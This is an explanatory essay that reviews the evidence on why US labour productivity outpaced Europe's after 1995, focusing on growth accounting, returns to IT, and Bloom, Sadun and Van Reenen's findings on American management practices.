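# Management practices and cross-country differences in the returns to information technology

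## Where the productivity gap between the United States and Europe opened after 1995

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it is the main determinant of living standards in the long run. For decades after the Second World War, it grew faster in Western Europe than in the United States, as European firms caught up with American ones. Around 1995, it began to grow faster in the United States. Economists soon connected the change with information technology (IT), meaning computers and software, or with information and communications technology (ICT), which also includes communications equipment. A firm's or an economy's stock of this technology is its IT or ICT capital.

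The reversal is puzzling because firms in Frankfurt and Chicago could buy the same computers at similar prices. If IT lies behind the divergence, European firms either bought less of it or got less out of what they bought. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen later argued that European firms got less out of it because of how they manage people. If so, management practices and IT are complements, meaning that each raises the return to the other. For example, software that tracks every salesperson's results is worth more to a firm that pays and promotes on results. Their evidence comes from individual firms, whereas the puzzle emerged from industry statistics, which are consistent with several other explanations.

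The standard account of the reversal is *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer 2008). American output per hour grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 2.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2006. In the EU-15, the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before May 2004, growth fell from 2.4 to 1.5 percent. Growth varied widely among these countries. *Market services productivity across Europe and the US* (Inklaar, Timmer and van Ark 2008) reports annual growth after 1995 of 4.2 percent in Ireland and 2.5 percent in Sweden and Finland, all faster than in the United States, but only 0.4 percent in Italy and a slight decline in Spain.

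Rising employment seems to explain little of Europe's productivity slowdown in these years. If the new workers were less skilled, they would lower average output per hour for a while, but the effect is probably small. *Europe's Productivity Gap* (van Ark, 2005) cites estimates for OECD countries in which a 1 percent rise in participation lowers productivity by less than 0.3 percent, and the effect fades within five years. The share of university-educated workers in European service industries also kept rising after 1995.

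### Growth accounting

Growth accounting is the usual method for tracing where productivity growth came from. Write Y for output, H for hours worked, C for ICT capital, K for all other capital, and Q for the composition of the workforce, which rises when better-educated people work more of the hours. Then

Δln(Y/H) = a·Δln(C/H) + b·Δln(K/H) + c·Δln Q + Δln A

Here Δln is a growth rate, measured as the change in the natural logarithm, and a, b and c are the shares of ICT capital, other capital and labour in total income, which add up to one. The terms in C and K measure capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour worked. The last term is growth in multifactor productivity (MFP), which many economists call total factor productivity. Statisticians cannot observe it directly, so they calculate it as what remains after subtracting the other terms.

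The accounts use income shares as estimates of output elasticities. The output elasticity of IT is the percentage by which output rises when IT capital rises by 1 percent and other inputs stay the same. In competitive markets, a firm keeps buying computers until the last one earns just what it costs, so IT's share of income equals its output elasticity. Computers are expensive to hold because they lose value fast. Inklaar and colleagues put the yearly cost at 50 to 60 percent of the purchase price, compared with less than 10 percent for a building. This high yearly cost gives ICT a heavy weight in the accounts, even though service firms spend nearly three times as much on other assets.

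Growth accounting measures the contribution of ICT by its cost. If computers in a well-run firm earn more than they cost, the surplus is counted as multifactor productivity (MFP). A large MFP gap between two economies is therefore equally compatible with explanations that involve ICT and those that don't.

van Ark and colleagues applied the method to EU KLEMS, a database of output and inputs by industry that a European research consortium built for comparisons of this kind. It had enough detail for ten EU countries. They looked at the market economy, which leaves out government, health, education and real estate. From 1995 to 2004 labour productivity there grew by 3.0 percent a year in the United States and by 1.5 percent in the ten. MFP accounts for about 1.1 points of the difference and ICT capital for about 0.3, which leaves roughly a tenth of a point for other capital and workforce composition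 together. European firms did invest less in ICT. It just wasn't the main thing.

The same 1.5-point gap can also be split by industry, weighting each industry's productivity growth by its share of value added. Market services, chiefly retail, wholesale, transport, finance and business services, contributed 1.8 points a year to American growth and 0.5 to European growth. Industries that produce ICT contributed 0.9 points in the United States and 0.5 in Europe, so they explain a fairly small part of the gap. These differences sum to 1.7 points, slightly more than the whole gap, so the remaining industries together must have contributed slightly more in Europe. *Productivity and Economic Growth in Europe* (Timmer, Inklaar and colleagues, 2011) extended the period to 2007 with updated data and still found that market services contributed 1.8 points in the United States and 0.6 in Europe.

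Within market services, figures for individual countries are more informative than the European average. The table gives Inklaar and colleagues' calculations of annual percentage growth in output per hour from 1995 to 2004, and the percentage points that each source contributed. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Country | Output per hour | ICT capital | Other capital | Workforce composition | MFP |
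|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Netherlands | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| France | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Denmark | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Germany | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Spain | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Italy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Danish service industries got as large a contribution from ICT capital as American ones did, but their productivity growth still fell from 3.0 percent a year before 1995 to 0.9 percent after. That is hard to explain if spending on computers drives everything. Italy got the smallest contribution from ICT of any country in the table, yet ICT explains only 1.2 of the 3.0 points that separate it from the United States. The Netherlands matched American MFP growth with much less ICT, which is hard to reconcile with the idea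 that all Europeans lack some ingredient that Americans have.

### What the residual may hold

Measured multifactor productivity (MFP) reflects new technology, but also reorganisation, economies of scale, unmeasured inputs and measurement error. Industry-level MFP also rises when efficient firms take customers from inefficient ones, even if no firm improves.

Retailing combines most of these factors, and van Ark and colleagues use it as their example. American chains developed new store formats, rebuilt their logistics and used IT to schedule deliveries and staff. In *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?*, Fernald and Inklaar (2020) use the examples of Walmart and Costco, which were much better than their competitors at using ICT to run distribution and at reorganising themselves to do so. The two chains expanded, and less efficient shops closed or shrank.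 Much of the productivity gain in American retailing came from this spread of national chains.

The large-store format of American retail chains was partly a matter of management, but a European chain that wanted to copy it could run into zoning rules that kept large stores out and laws that limited opening hours. American chains also benefited from deregulated trucking, which made it easier to move goods on a tight schedule. A retailer that cannot get permission to build a store gains little from a first-rate inventory system. Regulation can therefore lower the return to IT just as weak management can, and the two effects look the same in industry data.

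van Ark and colleagues are careful on this point. They locate the gap in market services and offer several causes, which they describe as not mutually exclusive: lower ICT investment, a small ICT-producing sector and slower MFP growth, with the functioning of European labour markets and heavy product-market regulation underneath. They do not attribute the gap to management alone. In his earlier paper van Ark put most of the weight on institutions that give good firms too little room to grow and keep failing firms from closing. Inklaar and colleagues do suggest that technology in services may have more to do with organisation, management and work practices than with hardware, but they had no measure of any of these.

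One study related multifactor productivity (MFP) growth in nine service industries, in eleven countries from 1980 to 2004, to OECD indices of barriers to entry. The average level of barriers had no detectable effect. In post and telecommunications, which nearly every country opened up during the 1990s, lower barriers went with clearly faster MFP growth, but in transport they made little difference. The test is close to uninformative for retail because the index began only in 1996 and hardly changed afterwards, and a summary index may miss restrictions such as zoning. Fernald and Inklaar, citing the economist Thomas Philippon, give another reason to doubt that regulation explains the gap. In 1995 nearly all European countries regulated product markets more tightly than the United States did. By 2008 most regulated them less tightly, but European productivity had not caught up.

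Inklaar and colleagues used the same kind of regression to test whether ICT earned more than it cost. If it did, MFP should have grown faster where firms used more ICT. They found a slightly negative relationship when they measured ICT use by the growth of ICT capital, and no relationship when they used their preferred measure, ICT's share of costs. They conclude that ICT, like other assets, earns its marginal product.

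This counts against the view that good management earns a premium on IT, but less than it seems to, because the main regressions estimate a common effect for all eleven countries, ten of them European. If American firms earned a premium and European firms earned none, pooling them would mostly hide the American premium. Inklaar and colleagues mention two earlier studies, by Basu and others in 2004 and by O'Mahony and Vecchi in 2005, that found above-normal returns to ICT in the United States but not in Britain.

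### The measurement of services output

These findings depend on statistics for services, whose output is hard to measure. Statisticians calculate the volume of output by dividing revenue by a price index, which has to track the price of the same service at constant quality. Constant quality is hard to define for a bank account or a consultant's advice. If American statisticians counted quality improvements that European statisticians missed, part of the gap would be a measurement artefact.

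Inklaar and colleagues draw on an audit of European practice around the year 2000, in which national statistical offices graded their own methods of measuring output as A (the most appropriate), B (acceptable) or C (unacceptable). C methods covered 26 percent of value added in market services on average, with 22 percent in retail and wholesale, 46 percent in finance and a share as high in business services. Inklaar and colleagues conclude that the output figures are fairly accurate, though not perfect. Two of them also compared the usual retail deflators with a conceptually better method and found that growth rates changed somewhat but the broad pattern across countries held.

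That reply is decent for retail and wholesale, where much of the difference between the United States and Europe arose, but weaker for finance, where the difference was also large. The offices assessed their own methods, the audit did not cover the United States, and the share of C methods ranged from 5 percent in one country to 77 percent in another.

Comparisons of productivity levels are even less reliable. Wendy Carlin, the paper's discussant, pointed out that its preferred MFP measure ranked Italy first in financial services in 2004 and the United States first in only one of nine service industries. She suspected that the Italian figure reflected profits from weak competition more than efficiency. Growth rates are less affected by such problems, and the 1995 break appears in growth rates.

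### Revised data and the gap since 2004

Data revisions have weakened the original account more than bad deflators have. In *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023) compile newer figures in which multifactor productivity growth picked up after 1995 about as much in northern Europe as in the United States. German labour productivity slowed mainly because capital deepening weakened, and French labour productivity mainly because the workforce's composition improved more slowly. Estimates for 1995–2007 differ across vintages of EU KLEMS.

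The measured gap also depends on the end year. Fernald and Inklaar find that northern Europe lost about half a percent a year against the United States from 1995 to 2005, then made up the loss in 2006 and 2007, just after the 2008 study's growth accounts end. Other datasets, including the OECD's, still show most European countries behind over the whole period. The reversal in output per hour holds despite these differences, at least for the large continental economies, but the 1.1 points that the original study assigned to MFP are much less certain.

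In the newer data, market services still separate fast-growing countries from slow ones between 1995 and 2007, but not after 2007. Multifactor productivity (MFP) growth was then weak nearly everywhere. Fernald and Inklaar see no industry that would explain this weakness, and they do not think the 2008 financial crisis was the main cause. Europe's trend MFP growth had already fallen from 0.9 percent a year in the early 1990s to 0.4 percent just before the crisis. The crisis may then have lowered it further in some northern countries. American MFP growth had also dropped before the crisis, from 1.2 percent a year in 1995–2005 to under 0.2 percent. American firms' better use of IT can therefore explain about a decade of divergence, and extending that explanation to thirty years would need separate evidence.

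The gap in output per hour has kept widening. From 1995 to 2025, output per hour rose by 85 percent in the United States and 29 percent in the euro area, according to *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which combines US data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics with European data from the European Central Bank. Conference Board data in McKinsey's *European productivity revival plan* show a smaller difference, with growth from 1997 to 2023 of nearly 55 percent in the United States and about 20 percent in the five largest European economies.

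Better industry data would not isolate the effect of management. An American retailer differs from a German one in its managers, but also in its customers, its competitors and the planning law it faces, and an industry average mixes these together. Jonathan Temple, the other discussant of the market-services paper, suggested looking at differences between firms, since a country with a long tail of weak firms will have a low average. An American-owned shop in Britain has to obey British planning law, so data on multinationals could help separate the effect of the firm from the effect of the country, as Stephen Redding proposed in the same discussion.

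## What happened to IT productivity in British establishments owned by Americans

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) tested whether American firms get more out of computers because of the firms themselves or because of where they are, for reasons such as lighter regulation or a larger home market. If the advantage belongs to the firms, their British sites should have some of it too, whereas if it comes from location, those sites should do no better with computers than anyone else's. The paper used data on about 11,000 British establishments (business units such as a shop, an office or a factory). Data on sites in the United States would not have worked as well, because American firms have a home advantage there.

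American-owned establishments in Britain should be compared with those owned by other multinationals. Operating abroad is expensive, so firms that do it tend to be good whatever their nationality, and a lead over purely domestic British firms would be weak evidence of a specifically American advantage. A lead over other multinationals would be evidence against explanations based on advantages that exist only in the United States. It would not show how American firms became better at using IT, since they may have developed that skill by facing tough competitors at home and then taken it to Britain.

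### Management in the production function

Bloom and colleagues start from a production function, an equation that relates an establishment's output to its inputs:

Y = A · O^ω · C^(α + σO) · L^(β − σO) · K^γ · M^μ

Y is gross output, C is IT capital, L is employment, K is other capital, M is materials and A is general efficiency. O stands for the management practices that may complement IT. The exponent on C, α + σO, is the output elasticity of IT, so management raises that elasticity by σO. It lowers the exponent on labour by the same amount, which leaves returns to scale unchanged. If α is 0.01, 10 percent more IT capital raises output by about 0.1 percent when σO is zero and by about 0.5 percent when σO is 0.04.

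The British data contain no measure of O. But when the equation is written in logarithms and per worker, it contains the term (α + σO) · ln(C/L), so a regression can estimate a separate coefficient on IT for each type of owner. The American coefficient minus that of other multinationals equals σ times the difference in their average O. This is positive if IT and O are complements and American firms have more O. It would also be positive if American firms had more of anything else that makes computers more productive, so the argument depends on ruling out those alternatives.

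### The data and the main result

Bloom and colleagues matched the annual business survey from Britain's Office for National Statistics to the office's surveys of IT spending, which gave them 21,746 observations from 1995 to 2003. The data exclude finance. US multinationals owned about 8 percent of the establishments and other multinationals owned 31 percent. IT capital means hardware only, according to the web appendix. Bloom and colleagues added up each establishment's spending on computers and wrote off 36 percent of the stock every year.

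In 2001, output per worker was 24 percent above the industry average at US-owned sites and 15 percent above it at those of other multinationals. IT capital per worker was 52 percent above average at US-owned sites and 20 percent above it at those of other multinationals. When the regression controls for labour, materials and non-IT capital, US-owned sites are still 3.2 percentage points more productive than those of other multinationals. Controlling for IT capital as well reduces this gap by only 0.2 points. Having more computers therefore explains very little of the US-owned sites' lead, but they may get more output from each computer.

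The preferred estimates include establishment fixed effects, which remove any permanent difference between sites by comparing each site with itself over time. The table shows the elasticities, with standard errors in brackets.

| | IT-intensive sectors | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity at domestic sites | 0.012 (0.005) | 0.016 (0.004) |
| Extra at US-owned sites | 0.037 (0.014) | −0.006 (0.010) |
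| Extra at other multinationals' sites | 0.000 (0.006) | 0.001 (0.005) |
| Observations | 7,784 | 13,962 |

In IT-intensive sectors, the difference between American and other multinationals has a p-value of 0.009, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in a hundred samples. Across all sectors together, the American advantage is only 0.009, with a standard error about as large, so the finding depends on separating IT-intensive sectors from the rest. Bloom and colleagues took this classification from Kevin Stiroh's earlier work on industries' use of IT in the United States, so they did not choose it to suit their result.

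The US extra varies within the IT-intensive group. It is 0.087 and precisely estimated in retail, where American productivity pulled ahead, but only 0.023 in wholesale, about one standard error from zero. In business services, most of which the appendix lists outside the IT-intensive group, it is 0.075 but imprecisely estimated.

Bloom and colleagues write that doubling IT capital is associated with 4.9 percent higher productivity at a US-owned site, which slightly misreads the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.049, doubling IT capital multiplies output by 2^0.049, or about 1.035, a gain of 3.5 percent. The 4.9 percent figure roughly fits a one-unit rise in the logarithm of IT capital, which multiplies the stock by 2.7. For a domestic site, the gain from doubling is 0.9 percent instead of 1.2, so the ranking of owners stays the same.

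A more serious concern is that the 7,784 observations in IT-intensive sectors come from 4,059 establishments, an average of fewer than two each. Sites that appear only once don't help a fixed-effects regression estimate the return to IT, so the estimate depends on short-run changes at sites that appear repeatedly. In 2001, only 260 of the sites in these sectors were American-owned.

The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the model. IT costs the average establishment about 1 percent of revenue, close to the domestic elasticity of 0.012. In the model, as in growth accounting, IT's share of revenue should equal its elasticity, so an elasticity four times as high should lead US-owned sites to hold about four times as much IT relative to output. In IT-intensive sectors, their IT stock was 4 percent of value added, compared with 3 percent at other sites. Slow adjustment might explain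 some of this gap. Without fixed effects, the elasticities are 0.075 for US-owned sites and 0.037 for domestic ones, a ratio of two, which is easier to believe. The difference between them is 0.038, almost the same as with fixed effects.

If IT is worth more to American firms, they should want more of it. In these sectors, US-owned sites do have about 14 percent more IT per worker than other multinationals' sites of similar output in the same industry, though the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

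### Before and after takeovers

American firms might buy the British establishments that already use computers best. Fixed effects do not rule this out, because they control for an establishment's average productivity but not for its return to IT. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at establishments in IT-intensive sectors that were taken over during the period, and compared those bought by American firms with those bought by other multinationals or British firms. The comparison ran from three years before the takeover to three years after it, excluding the takeover year.

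Before the takeover, sites that American firms later bought had no advantage over those that British firms later bought. Their IT elasticity was 0.067 lower, with a standard error of 0.075. After the takeover, it was 0.054 higher, with a standard error of 0.027, while sites bought by other multinationals showed almost no difference from British-bought sites. The American advantage was a statistically insignificant 0.019 in the first year and 0.066 in the second and third. This delay fits the idea that new owners need time to reorganise work before computers raise productivity. When Bloom and colleagues excluded British buyers and compared only multinationals, the American advantage in the second and third years was 0.130.

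The design is good, but the samples are small, with 261 observations from before takeovers and 1,006 from after them. The first group is smaller because a merger wave came at the start of the period, and many of the sites in the second group must therefore be missing from the first. The regressions have no establishment fixed effects, so differences between the two sets of sites can affect the comparison. The change in the American coefficient from before to after takeover has a p-value of 0.097, above the usual 5 percent threshold.

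The estimate from before the takeovers is too imprecise to rule out that American firms bought establishments that already used IT more productively. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.08, which includes the 0.054 estimated for American sites afterwards. The lack of evidence for a prior advantage therefore doesn't establish that there was none. In an earlier working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader sample of 4,888 observations, which is somewhat reassuring, although the two samples overlap.

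Criscuolo and Martin (2009), in *Multinationals and U.S. productivity leadership*, reached the opposite conclusion about American takeovers in Britain. They attribute the additional American productivity advantage to American firms buying plants that were already highly productive. In a 2004 draft, which covers about 19,000 manufacturing plants from 1996 to 2000, they estimate that these plants were about 10 percent more productive than those other multinationals bought.

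Both studies could be right, since one concerns the overall level of productivity and the other the return to IT, and a factory can be very productive but still get an ordinary return on its computers. Manufacturing plants are also weak evidence about retail, where the IT result is strong. But Bloom and colleagues also suggest that American firms may prefer badly managed sites. In their model a takeover brings a fixed cost of disruption, so the buyer with the best practices gains most from a site with a lot to improve. Their point estimates are in that direction but are not statistically significant. Criscuolo and Martin's much larger sample deserves more weight on the question of which plants Americans buy, at least for manufacturing.

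### Prices, software and the timing of investment

Multinationals can shift profits between countries by changing the prices their subsidiaries charge one another, which is called transfer pricing. If American parents shifted more profit into Britain than others did, their British sites would look more productive than they are. Bloom and colleagues argue that this should distort the coefficients on all inputs, especially materials. When they let every coefficient differ by owner, the IT coefficient was still 0.033 higher for American-owned sites, and the other American differences were jointly insignificant (p = 0.62). The materials coefficient was also 0.033 higher, but with a standard error of 0.038, and this difference is small relative to a materials elasticity of about 0.5. They add that shops buy mostly from independent suppliers, which leaves less room for transfer pricing in the industry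 where the American IT advantage is strong.

Higher mark-ups could also make American-owned establishments look more productive, because the data record revenue and not physical output. Again, this should affect all inputs, not just IT. Bloom and colleagues also added controls for industry output, which let them estimate mark-ups for each type of owner. They found no significant difference between American and other multinationals, and the additional IT coefficient for American-owned establishments stayed at 0.037. Computers may still help American firms improve quality and charge more for it, but that higher price would be part of the return to IT.

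The IT stock excludes software, and an American parent may supply its British sites with systems it wrote at home. Their hardware would then look more productive because it runs better software. Software costs much less to copy than to write, so large firms should have more of it per worker. Bloom and colleagues tested whether the parent's worldwide size raised the return to IT and found that it did not. The extra return for US-owned sites was 0.043 in this smaller sample of 2,205 observations. It also remained when they added a direct measure of software spending, which includes charges from the parent. But they describe the software data in their appendix as noisy, with many imputed values. Worldwide size is also a crude stand-in for good internal systems, so American software could still be part of the explanation.

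The timing of investment raises another difficulty. A manager who expects a good year may buy computers in advance, and the regression would then credit the computers with the good year. Bloom and colleagues point out that this would have to happen only with IT, only at American-owned sites and only in IT-intensive sectors. That is a fair argument, and it does more for their case than the alternative estimators they tried:

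- The Olley–Pakes method uses a firm's investment to infer the productivity that its managers can see and statisticians cannot. It gives an elasticity of 0.077 for American sites and 0.035 for other multinationals, but the gap is only about as large as its own standard error.
- A method that uses past inputs to predict current ones gives extras of 0.052 and 0.016 over domestic sites. The difference has a p-value of 0.09, from just 978 observations.

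The American advantage held up in two further checks. The first tested whether it arises because only exceptional firms expand to another continent. If so, Japanese and other non-European multinationals should have the same advantage, but they do not (p = 0.012). The second addressed the possibility that American sites might employ more skilled people. With average wages as a proxy for skill, the advantage falls to 0.028 but remains significant.

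Overall, transfer pricing and mark-ups look like poor explanations of the result. Cherry-picking and software remain possible.

### The claim to explain half the gap

Bloom and colleagues use the British coefficient to estimate how much of the transatlantic gap IT use can explain. IT capital per hour grew by about 22 percent a year in both the United States and Europe, a figure they take from Timmer and van Ark (2005), in *Does information and communication technology drive EU-US productivity growth differentials?* With an elasticity 0.037 higher, American firms in IT-intensive sectors would gain

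0.22 × 3.7 = 0.81 percentage points a year.

These sectors account for about half of employment, so the whole economy would gain about 0.4 points. American labour productivity grew at least 0.8 points faster than Europe's from 1995 to 2004, so this gain would equal about half of the difference.

Sampling error alone makes this figure very uncertain. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.0144, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.009 to 0.065. Applying the same arithmetic to those endpoints gives a range of 0.1 to 0.7 points a year, or between an eighth and nearly nine-tenths of the gap.

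The choice of specification matters almost as much. The 0.037 is an elasticity of gross output, but the gap is in GDP per hour, a value-added measure. In the value-added regression, the extra elasticity for US-owned establishments is 0.068, which would raise the contribution to 0.75 points and explain nearly the whole gap, though that estimate is even less precise. The working-paper version had a gross-output coefficient of 0.028, which would give 0.3 points.

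The estimate must also be consistent with the industry growth accounts, which attribute only about 0.3 points of the gap to ICT capital and most of the rest to multifactor productivity. In the basic model, a higher IT elasticity raises only the ICT contribution. As the web appendix also notes, better use of IT can explain some of the multifactor productivity component only if something, such as the cost of adjusting IT capital, keeps IT's measured share of income below its true elasticity.

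Timmer and van Ark found that ICT capital deepening and the production of ICT goods almost fully explained the American lead from 1995 to 2001. That leaves little for a separate management effect in those years, although better management may be one reason American firms invested more in ICT. The calculation also leaves out some of Europe's slowdown, part of which a column on the economics site VoxEU traces to commodity industries that do not use ICT intensively.

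The calculation's largest assumption is that all firms in the IT-intensive half of the American economy get the same extra return on IT as US-owned sites in Britain. Most American firms have no foreign subsidiaries, and those that do are probably better than average, so the true figure for the economy could be lower. It could also be higher if subsidiaries adopt only some of their parents' practices. Data from Britain alone cannot show which effect is larger.

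## Whether measured management practices explain the American advantage

Bloom and colleagues built a second panel from seven European countries to test whether management explains why American owners get more out of computers. In this panel, they could give each firm a management score and check whether the American advantage shrinks when the regression includes that score.

### How the survey scores a firm

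The scores come from a telephone survey run by the Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre in London. Fifty-one interviewers questioned managers at about 4,000 firms in Europe, the United States and Asia in the summer of 2006. They rated each firm from 1 to 5 on each of 18 practices, grouped into shop-floor operations, monitoring, targets and people management.

The interviewers asked open questions, such as how the firm promotes its employees, because most managers would presumably say yes if asked whether they promote on merit. The interviewers kept asking for examples until they could judge what the firm usually did. The managers did not know that anyone was scoring their answers.

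Four of the 18 practices make up the people-management score: how hard a firm works to hire talent, whether it promotes on ability and effort or on length of service, how strongly it rewards good performance, and how it deals with poor performers. Bloom and colleagues rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They assume only that a high score reflects a different style that goes well with IT, not that it means better management. On average, American firms score over half a standard deviation above firms elsewhere, and the European subsidiaries of US multinationals also score well above those of other multinationals.

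These four are worth singling out because IT changes who does what. Bloom and colleagues cite a study of American banks in the 1980s. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, while personal computers let staff sell mortgages and insurance directly to customers, which had mostly been the branch manager's job. A bank that could not retrain or dismiss tellers, or that paid good and bad sellers the same, would presumably have gained less from the same technology.

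A second argument comes from economic theory. When managers don't know the best use of a new technology, a firm can do better by letting employees experiment and rewarding them for results. The management score fits this argument less well, because none of its four questions is about who makes decisions.

### The seven-country panel

The survey included 1,633 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Bloom and colleagues matched 720 of them to company accounts and to data from Harte-Hanks, a marketing company that surveys firms' IT equipment. This gave 2,555 annual observations from 1999 to 2006. They measured IT by computers per worker and output by sales per worker. The regressions omit materials because most company accounts do not report them, and this makes the IT elasticities much larger than the British ones.

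In simplified form, the regression is

ln(Y/L) = α·ln(C/L) + δ·US·ln(C/L) + σ·O·ln(C/L) + other terms

Here Y is sales, L is employment, C is the number of computers, US equals one for a US multinational and zero otherwise, and O is the people-management score. If management explains the American advantage, σ should be positive and δ should fall towards zero when the regression includes O. The table shows both coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. Each row builds on the one above.

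| Regression | Extra IT elasticity of US multinationals (δ) | People management × IT (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership only | 0.179 (0.073) | not included |
| With people management | 0.078 (0.072) | 0.140 (0.034) |
| With firm fixed effects | 0.052 (0.071) | 0.128 (0.077) |
| With graduates × IT | 0.019 (0.079) | 0.099 (0.058) |

The first row shows the British finding in a wider set of countries. US multinationals have a higher IT elasticity than domestic firms, while other multinationals do not (−0.026). In the second row, a domestic firm with an average people management score has an elasticity of about 0.15, and a score one standard deviation higher roughly doubles it. The American advantage falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant.

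Bloom and colleagues conclude that people management accounts for most of the American advantage. The point estimates support that only loosely, because the 95 percent interval around the remaining 0.078 runs from about −0.06 to 0.22, which includes both zero and the original 0.179. But four questions in one telephone interview can measure management only roughly. Random error in the score would normally bias σ towards zero and attribute too much of the advantage to the ownership variable, so management could matter more than the table suggests.

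Fixed effects barely change σ but more than double its standard error, so it is significant only at the 10 percent level. They also make the elasticity for an average-scoring domestic firm slightly negative (−0.049, with a standard error of 0.060). Perhaps computers have a positive return only in firms with high scores, but year-to-year changes in the number of computers may be too noisy to estimate the average return.

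Bloom and colleagues also tested whether operations, targets, monitoring or all 18 practices together raise the return to IT. These interactions are positive but smaller than the one for people management, and none is significant. Because the researchers had theoretical reasons to focus on people management, these results modestly support their account.

### The American lead in IT investment

Firms that score one standard deviation higher on people management buy about 14 percent more computers per worker, but this explains little of the American lead in IT investment. US multinationals have 0.260 log points (about 30 percent) more computers per worker than domestic firms. Controlling for people management reduces this gap to 0.215 log points, or by about a sixth. American firms must buy more computers mostly for other reasons, or because of aspects of management that the four questions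 do not cover.

These figures also imply how much better managed the American firms in this sample were. For the coefficient to fall by 0.045 when a standard deviation of management is worth 0.127, US multinationals must have scored about 0.36 standard deviations above comparable domestic firms. Multiplying that difference by σ gives the extra elasticity that management should explain:

0.140 × 0.36 ≈ 0.05

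That is less than a third of 0.179. The share explained by management in the regression is twice as large, which could be because a few high-scoring American firms with unusual levels of computer use heavily influence the estimate. Management probably explains some of the American advantage, but "most" is a generous reading.

### Why American firms manage differently

Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for the American style of management. American firms face tougher competition at home, and fewer of them are family firms that pass control to the eldest son. The United States also has more graduates and lighter labour regulation, which should favour people management in particular.

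They argue that the management gap is old, quoting a Marshall Plan mission of 1947 that credited America's productivity lead chiefly to efficient management. An existing gap would help explain the timing of the divergence, because the faster fall in IT prices after 1995 could have made the gap matter more without any change in how firms were run.

The same reasons also provide rival explanations. IT may be worth more to firms with educated workers, and US multinationals employ more graduates. The last row of the table tests this by letting the return to computers vary with the share of graduates. The interaction with the graduate share is positive but insignificant (0.070, standard error 0.048), while the interaction with people management falls by about a fifth and stays significant at the 10 percent level. So skills don't obviously explain the management result. But firms with more graduates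 also tend to have better people management, and 720 firms is a small sample for separating the two effects.

Labour regulation is harder to rule out. Across countries, people-management scores have a correlation of 0.71 with a World Bank index of employment flexibility. This is unsurprising, since one of the four questions is about how firms deal with poor performers, which the law restricts. Regulation might lower the return to IT by making firms manage people differently, or it might do so directly, for example by making it expensive to dismiss the tellers that a cash machine replaces.

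Bloom and colleagues' regressions include country dummies for each year, which remove differences between countries in average productivity but not in the return to IT. If the return to IT is higher in countries with flexible labour markets, and firms there also have higher management scores, the estimated effect of management could include an effect of labour law.

The best evidence against a purely legal explanation is that American subsidiaries in Europe score higher than those of other multinationals in the same countries. But law does seem to have some influence. One study listed by the World Management Survey, the research programme that grew out of these interviews, covered 35,000 American factories in 2010 and 2015. It found that right-to-work laws, which stop unions and employers from making union fees a condition of employment, increased the use of incentive practices. A European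 government that wanted American returns to IT might therefore have to change its labour law as well as persuade managers to change their habits.

### Factories, shops and the German case

The productivity gap opened mainly in services, but the management scores appear to come from factories. The survey's standard version covers only manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 employees, as Schivardi and Schmitz (2020) explain in *The IT Revolution and Southern Europe's Two Lost Decades*. The World Management Survey also describes a private equity study of over 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in Asia, Europe and the United States, a sample with about the same size and geographic coverage as the 2006 survey. The seven-country panel therefore almost certainly excludes retailers and wholesalers, although the British data show the strongest American advantage in retail.

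Applying the panel's results to services requires two further assumptions, that American service firms also manage people differently and that this raises their return to IT too. Later surveys in the same programme provide some support for the first assumption, as they found that American retailers are well managed by international standards. The British retail result is the only support for the second, and it is indirect.

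Germany is a problem for the theory that management determines the gains from IT. German firms have high people-management scores despite strict labour regulation, and they rank above British firms. Yet productivity in German market services grew less than a third as fast as in Britain after 1995.

Bloom and colleagues link Germany's scores to its skilled workforce and its small number of family firms run by eldest sons. A defender of the theory could reply that German factories are well managed and German shops are not. That is possible, but it weakens the overall case, because if factory scores are a poor guide to how shops are managed, the panel is also weak evidence about the sectors where Europe fell behind.

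The timing of the survey is another difficulty. The interviewers scored each firm in 2006, but the data on computers and sales go back to 1999, and Bloom and colleagues treat practices as fixed over those years. National averages seem stable. Schivardi and Schmitz find no significant trend from 2002 to 2014 in six of the seven countries they examine, with Portugal a possible exception. But practices at individual firms may still have changed.

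Firms that gained from IT might also have changed how they managed people afterwards, perhaps because software made individual performance easier to measure. Another study listed by the World Management Survey suggests that IT can change how firms organise work. It found that enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a firm's operations into one system, was associated with more autonomy for plant managers, while technologies that improve communication were associated with less. The seven-country panel has no experiment or sudden change in management that would show whether the management practices or the gains from IT came first.

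### Computers in American police departments

Evidence from outside the multinational surveys comes from police departments. Garicano and Heaton (2007), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed American departments from 1987 to 2003. They measured IT by how many of nine tasks a department had computerised, such as dispatching officers and recording arrests. The average share of tasks computerised rose from 11 to 64 percent.

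Police departments that adopted more IT trained their officers more and were more likely to require college education. They did not solve more crimes, and crime did not fall. Better record-keeping could have been part of the reason, since departments recorded about 10 percent more offences after computerizing their records. Garicano and Heaton checked for this and still found no gain.

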